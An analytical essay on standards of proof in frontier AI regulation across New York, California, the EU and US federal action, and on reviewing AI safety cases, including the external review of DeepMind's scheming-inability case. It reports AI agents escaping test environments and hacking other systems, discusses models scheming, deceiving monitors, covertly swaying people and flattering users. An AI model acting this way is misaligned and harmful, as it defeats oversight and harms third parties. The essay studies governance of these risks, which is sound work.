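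Small differences in wording could affect what the state has to prove. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" those risks. A vague framework is therefore easier to challenge in New York.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it happened. California gives them 15 days from discovering it. Suppose a developer estimates from its logs a 40% chance that a model deceived its monitors in a way that would count as an incident. That may be enough for a reasonable belief in New York, but in California the developer could say that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York's lower standard makes sense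 because an unnecessary report does little harm.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the requirement to file first resembles licensing. The regulator can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. It can also add reporting requirements, which California's emergency office has no general power to do.

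### The EU's requirement to justify the risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American laws. A provider that disagrees has to contest the presumption. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code. They assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. If 300 did and only 15 were at the frontier, the presumption would be correct for only one model in 20. The experts want providers to have a faster way to contest it.

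The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Under its terms, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the EU AI Act. The Act requires a provider that doesn't follow the code to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

A company that signs the Code must define in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must then apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for abilities that testers failed to draw out, later improvements, and safeguards that attackers get around. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. If a company's past tests underestimated its models by eight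 points on average, and a tier begins at 60, a score of 55 should not count as below the tier.

The company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report with:

- a detailed justification for that finding, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
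- an account of how the company decided to go ahead
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

This is close to a safety case. A regulator can use the samples to check whether the model tried a task and failed or refused to try it.

The Code still doesn't set a standard of proof. A company can express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", and it doesn't have to state how confident it is in the estimate. The evidence may also be limited before release. The rule about acceptable risk covers development and internal use, but the company must complete a full assessment only before market entry and when certain later changes occur. At earlier stages it can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, unless the results show that more is needed.

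### Is the difference between California and the EU real?

American state law mostly requires disclosure, while the Code requires a justified finding that the risk is acceptable. The difference is smaller in practice because developers choose the criteria under both.

Suppose the invented company wants to release its model to the public when the odds that it is safe are 56:1, but its board's standard for general release is 199:1. If the company has put that standard in its published framework, the release would breach SB 53. If the framework only describes how the board reviews test results, the release would probably be legal. Under the Code, the company would have to include its criteria, but it could adopt a looser standard of 49:1 and try to justify it to the AI Office.

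The two systems could also reinforce each other. If a company uses one framework for both markets, California could enforce the criteria that the company wrote for Europe. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards and best practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

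Enforcement differs much more. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also bears some burden of proof. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it can call for new safeguards when its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which seems a lower standard than "more likely than not". To fine a provider, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer therefore has to produce a justification, but the Commission has to build a case before it can punish the developer for a justification it considers poor.

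The Commission may use these powers first on OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could not enforce the Code's rule about development during much of training.

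### Federal action without a published standard

In one case, the US federal government went further than any of these laws had, and explained less. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

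As written, the framework gives developers at most a burden of production, since they provide access and the government examines the models. But during the 19-day withdrawal, doubt counted against Anthropic, so in practice the company bore the burden of persuasion. Outsiders can't tell what it had to show. The department might have thought the models were probably dangerous, or it might only have been unable to rule that out. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

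An agency needs less evidence of danger to withdraw a model for a few weeks than to ban it permanently. Suppose leaving an unsafe model available is 19 times as bad as pausing a safe one for a few weeks, and equally as bad as banning a safe one permanently. The pause is then justified if the chance that the model is unsafe is above 5%, and the ban only if it is above 50%. A 10% chance would therefore justify the pause but not the ban.

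A temporary order taking a model off the market should have an end date and stated grounds. The FDA, for example, can stop a first human trial only on grounds set out in regulation. Without published grounds, a company can't know what evidence would get the order lifted, and a government could use such orders to punish a company it disliked.

### Proof after the harm

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). As the plaintiff in a civil case, the state will ordinarily bear the burden of proving this by a preponderance of the evidence.

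Suppose the evidence available before the July test had shown a 35% chance that the safeguards were inadequate. A board applying the 0.80 standard for continuing training should have stopped, because that standard allows at most a 20% chance. But the state would lose in court if the evidence there still showed only a 35% chance. A developer can therefore escape liability for taking a risk that a sensible board would reject.

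The court will have some advantages over a board, since it will know what the agents did and the state can demand internal documents. But the court must avoid hindsight, because the state has to show what OpenAI could have foreseen before the attack. The security concerns that two employees reportedly raised with executives months earlier could help the state show this.

A lawsuit is a suitable remedy for this kind of harm, which was serious but limited. It is a poor substitute for proof in advance when the harm could be a pandemic, because a court can't reverse the deaths and the company probably couldn't pay the damages. The risk of being sued still gives developers a reason to be careful, and disclosure laws increase that risk. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the redacted information for five years, so it may still be available to a plaintiff.

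## Judging whether a safety case meets its standard

A board or regulator has to judge a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong, whereas a court judges them afterward. The board or regulator usually relies on a safety case that the developer wrote. Reviewers have to work out how much confidence the case supports and compare that with the standard of proof.

### A procedure for reviewers

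A reviewer can work through a safety case in eight steps:

1. Fix the exact claim and its scope, including the model, its tools and safeguards, its users, the period covered and the harm in question.
2. Check that the company chose its risk threshold, standard of proof and pass marks before it saw the results.
3. Test each inference by asking whether the sub-claims could all be true and the conclusion still false.
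4. List the defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and mark the ones the developer has answered.
5. Find the weakest link, the least certain step on which the conclusion depends.
6. Ask the developer how confident it is in the overall claim.
7. Decide whether the remaining doubt falls within the standard.
8. Record what would reopen the decision.

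The first three steps take little effort and can end a review early. If the claim doesn't cover the decision the board has to make, better test results won't help. A reviewer who starts with the results may also end up accepting whatever claim those results support.

The weakest sub-claim shows where more work would help. Suppose a conclusion depends on four sub-claims, to which the reviewer assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80. Even if the developer proved the first three beyond doubt, the argument would support a probability of only 0.80. Reviewers should identify the weakest sub-claim before they read the developer's view of it, so that they don't simply adopt that view.

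A case that fails usually goes back to its author. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team. The red team either returns it with feedback or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. They concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. For now, a reviewer will often have to choose between refusing a step and approving a narrower one.

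### How Assurance 2.0 works

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows most of these steps in use. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' favourable view of the method is not independent evidence that it works.

Under Assurance 2.0, the writer adds a side-claim to each argument to explain why the sub-claims are enough to support its conclusion. If the sub-claims are that a model can't steal its own weights and can't sabotage code, the side-claim might be that the model has no other way to cause serious harm. Because the side-claim is written down, a reviewer can challenge it.

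Reviewers then check that the conclusion follows from the sub-claims and that evidence supports each sub-claim. Next, they search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong, and examine the doubts that remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

Taken literally, that could be stricter than a standard of 0.95, which leaves room for a credible 3% doubt. In practice, the method lets a developer keep some doubts if it has assessed their risk, told the decision-maker and had the risk accepted. A developer can therefore deal with a defeater by showing that it is wrong, by changing the system or the claim so that it no longer matters, or by estimating the risk and asking the decision-maker to accept it, but not by just listing it as a limitation.

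### The DeepMind case under review

DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) only if it had both top human-level stealth and awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They first read it separately to avoid influencing one another, and already noticed many of the main problems at that stage. DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft of the reviewers' paper.

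The main claim was broader than the argument. The text covered severe harm through scheming, but the claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers harm done openly or by mistake. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. But the case then needs evidence that the oversight works, as well as evidence of what the model cannot do, and DeepMind described the oversight only in general terms.

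The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the case covered. They drew up their own description of a realistic deployment, with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model. A model that shows little awareness of its situation in a single session might gain more from notes it saved in earlier sessions.

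DeepMind had not stated how rigorous the safety case needed to be, so the reviewers had no standard to check it against. They borrowed three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour. DeepMind had described some of its own pass marks as "somewhat arbitrary".

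### A gap in the inference

The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the claim that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. They argued that either might be enough. A stealthy model with little awareness might find what it needs to know in its instructions, and a model that understood its situation but wasn't stealthy might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

The confidence a safety case can support depends heavily on whether severe harm requires two abilities together or just one of them. Suppose a board is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, the board can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one. If either ability is enough, the model must lack both, and the board can be only 81% sure of that. The same test results would therefore meet a 95%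 standard if harm requires both abilities, but fall well short of it if either is enough.

DeepMind required such exceptional stealth because, it argued, people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses of perhaps $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

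Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was above it, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Both incidents show that a single harmful change can get through ordinary checks even when nobody is hiding it, though because they were accidents, they don't show how easily a model could cause such damage deliberately.

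### Defeaters and the strength of the evidence

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, a model might act faster than its overseers could respond, or write code too advanced for them to follow. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these doubts. But it still said the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

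To weigh the test results, the reviewers thought in terms of likelihood ratios but reported their answers in words.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably notice and remove the constraints in DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
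| It lacks the awareness that would matter in real deployment | Weak |

The evidence supports the claim less strongly for real use than for the tests. Nine of the 11 awareness tests checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as only about three different tests. A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools. Of the five stealth tests, two gave substantial support for the claim and two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

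The reviewers didn't publish numbers because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but didn't find the results useful. A board could still make some use of the word "weak". To raise its probability that a model is safe from 0.80 to 0.95, a board needs evidence about five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Few people would call such evidence weak, so these tests should not have brought a board to 0.95 unless it was already close.

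The reviewers gave no overall confidence figure, and DeepMind hadn't given one either. The reviewers thought a figure would mean little until the argument was logically sound and DeepMind had dealt with the defeaters. That is reasonable, since a precise probability would be misleading if the conclusion didn't follow from its premises.

They wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a conclusion has not been justified, in response to DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One challenged DeepMind's reliance on tests, another its reliance on human oversight, and the last its lack of evidence about the company itself, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing. They did not conclude that the model was dangerous, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, showing that its conclusion is unjustified is enough to send the case back.

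DeepMind may have meant the case only as research. If so, it is unfair to criticise the case for lacking a full set of safety engineering documents, but the gap in the inference would still matter.

DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not name a measurable sign that would show the case was no longer valid. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and other abilities that the model had to lack for the case to hold. The review took three months, so a company that waited for a similar review would have one month left before the case expired. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Starting a review while the developer is still writing the case would save more time.

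### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers across the field have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. Advocates of safety cases for AI point to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If the AI versions leave out the methods those industries use, the record of safety cases in those industries is no reason to trust them.

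The main omission in many AI safety cases is the period before deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds at it is one late check on those choices. These safety cases instead argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that attaches test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's safety case.

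A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues cite a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' thinking and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life.

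One proposal is for developers to begin by listing hazards and to keep a log of what they have done about each one. Developers should remove a hazard if they can and otherwise make it less likely or less harmful. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In the proposal's worked example, a developer can't remove all knowledge of dangerous weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and then to reason about its safety rules before answering. The risk owner may also have to accept a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make models flatter their users.

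The example records sensible steps but doesn't measure how much risk remains after them, so a board would still need test results. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers design an engine from physics they understand well, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not carry over. But developers do choose the training data, the sandbox and the monitoring, and they can record why they thought those choices were safe.

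Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into separate parts, such as a "pretraining safety case", because early choices affect later risks. A company that decides separately on training, internal use and release could keep one case and update it before each decision.

They also recommend a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. If a $1 million monitor would prevent $20 million of expected harm, the company should install it even if the model already meets the standard of proof without it.

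A reviewer can test for paper safety by asking what the developer changed because of the safety case. If nothing changed, the developer was either very well prepared or never used the case to make decisions.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A good safety case used to be fairly strong evidence that somebody understood the system. It is weaker evidence when staff are in a hurry and an AI model can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that decision-makers should show that they understand a case before they rely on it.

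The decision-maker would write a statement claiming to understand four things well enough: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the case would respond to a change, challenge it, and say how it could be revised. Suggested exercises include defending the case without help from AI and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

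Nobody can follow every detail, so the statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust, with reasons for the trust. It also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a director may need only the result of a hacking test and not know how the test works. But if the decision depends on the training environment being offline, and the director doesn't understand how staff established that, they have to learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to approve. The final verdict is that the decision-maker's understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

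Barrett and colleagues also ask which simplifications a case relies on and whether they are accurate enough for the decision at hand. For example, treating a model as an employee may be good enough when one copy drafts reports, but it is much less accurate when thousands of copies write code faster than anyone can review it.

Four team members tried the method for 12 weeks, playing the roles of expert and decision-maker at an invented company that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case but couldn't, because it assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model, and dealt with harms far larger than the robot company's limit of $10 million.

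The team redesigned the system around the agent and changed the decision from deploying it to paying for better controls and more evidence. When they compared their argument with guidance on malicious employees, they noticed risks they had missed, such as the agent influencing staff. Writing the statements also made them admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it leads to better decisions. The team devised tests of understanding but never took them, and nobody reviewed the same case in the ordinary way for comparison. The method also doesn't settle how a chief executive can justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a research head who trusts the engineers. Understanding can't replace proof either, because a director may fully understand a case that is too weak to approve.

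### Who decides

At the leading companies, insiders make the final judgement.

| Company | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function", which its framework doesn't name | Outside experts help where needed when a model reaches an alert threshold |

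At OpenAI, the people who judge the evidence are separate from those who make the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. But the group consists of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI could usefully publish how often the company's leadership rejects the group's advice.

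It also matters whether the staff who prepare the evidence are independent. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team and said the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety. That arrangement protects their independence better than reporting to someone responsible for launch dates would. OpenAI plans to revise its framework, which may change these roles.

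At Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development and deployment decisions, settles how to interpret the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits this power in several ways. Staff can send a report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

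A named decision-maker is easier to hold to account than an unnamed function. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's governance function is independent of the people who want to release the model, because they don't know who belongs to it.

Outside reviewers generally can't block a decision, and their comments may come too late to influence it. Under Anthropic's formal process, executives normally approve the report before it goes to the board. The company sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board's review. That would help, but outside reviews would usually have to come before the executives' approval to inform the decision.

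### How a standard can slip

A developer that writes, judges and profits from its own safety case can lower the standard without anyone intending to. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives odds of 7:1 that a model is safe, and the company requires 19:1, a probability of 0.95. The case involves five judgement calls, such as whether a test resembles real use. The writers settle each one slightly in the company's favour, and each makes the evidence look 1.3 times as strong as it is. Together, the five calls multiply the odds by about 3.7, to 26:1, and the model passes. The company is in effect applying a standard of about 0.84 instead of 0.95.

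Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a red team mistakenly approves 20% of bad cases, and the writers resubmit each rejected case with only cosmetic changes. If the red team's mistakes are independent, a bad case has a 49% chance of being approved within three attempts. Reviewers should therefore keep every version and check that the writers have answered the original objection. A company can estimate how often reviewers approve bad cases by giving them some cases with planted mistakes.

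Recording the claim and the standard in a dated document makes both harder to change later. It does little about the five judgement calls, which need readers inclined to doubt the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders try to show that the system is not safe, to counter the writers' tendency to look for confirmation. They also want the company, not individual employees, to be the author of the case, so that criticism feels less personal. The company should still name the person who accepts the risk.

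Evidence that nobody outside the company can examine needs a separate rule. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim and what a reader would need to check it. A claim could carry full weight if those materials were published, and would carry strong but qualified weight if only confidential reviewers could see them. If nobody outside the company could see them, the claim could appear as background but could not support a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

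The proposal would not bind a company's own decisions, but its board could adopt the same rule. Some evidence about biological weapons is too dangerous to publish, but independent reviewers could examine most of it confidentially. The rule would be harsh where even confidential review was impossible, because the company might have sound evidence it couldn't use. A board that made an exception should at least record that its decision depended on evidence no independent reviewer had seen.

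Reviewers can also favour the company that chooses them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and advises against those whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers could meet that guideline and still fear losing them as clients. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning reviewers and paying them from a fee charged to every developer.
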